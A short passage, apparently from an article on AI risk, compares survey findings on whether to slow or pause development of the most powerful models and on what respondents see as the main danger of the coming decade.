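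Opinion on what to do may have moved further. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted to pause it. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and an equal share had preferred faster progress. But when Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, the largest group, 37.9%, named people misusing AI for purposes such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons.
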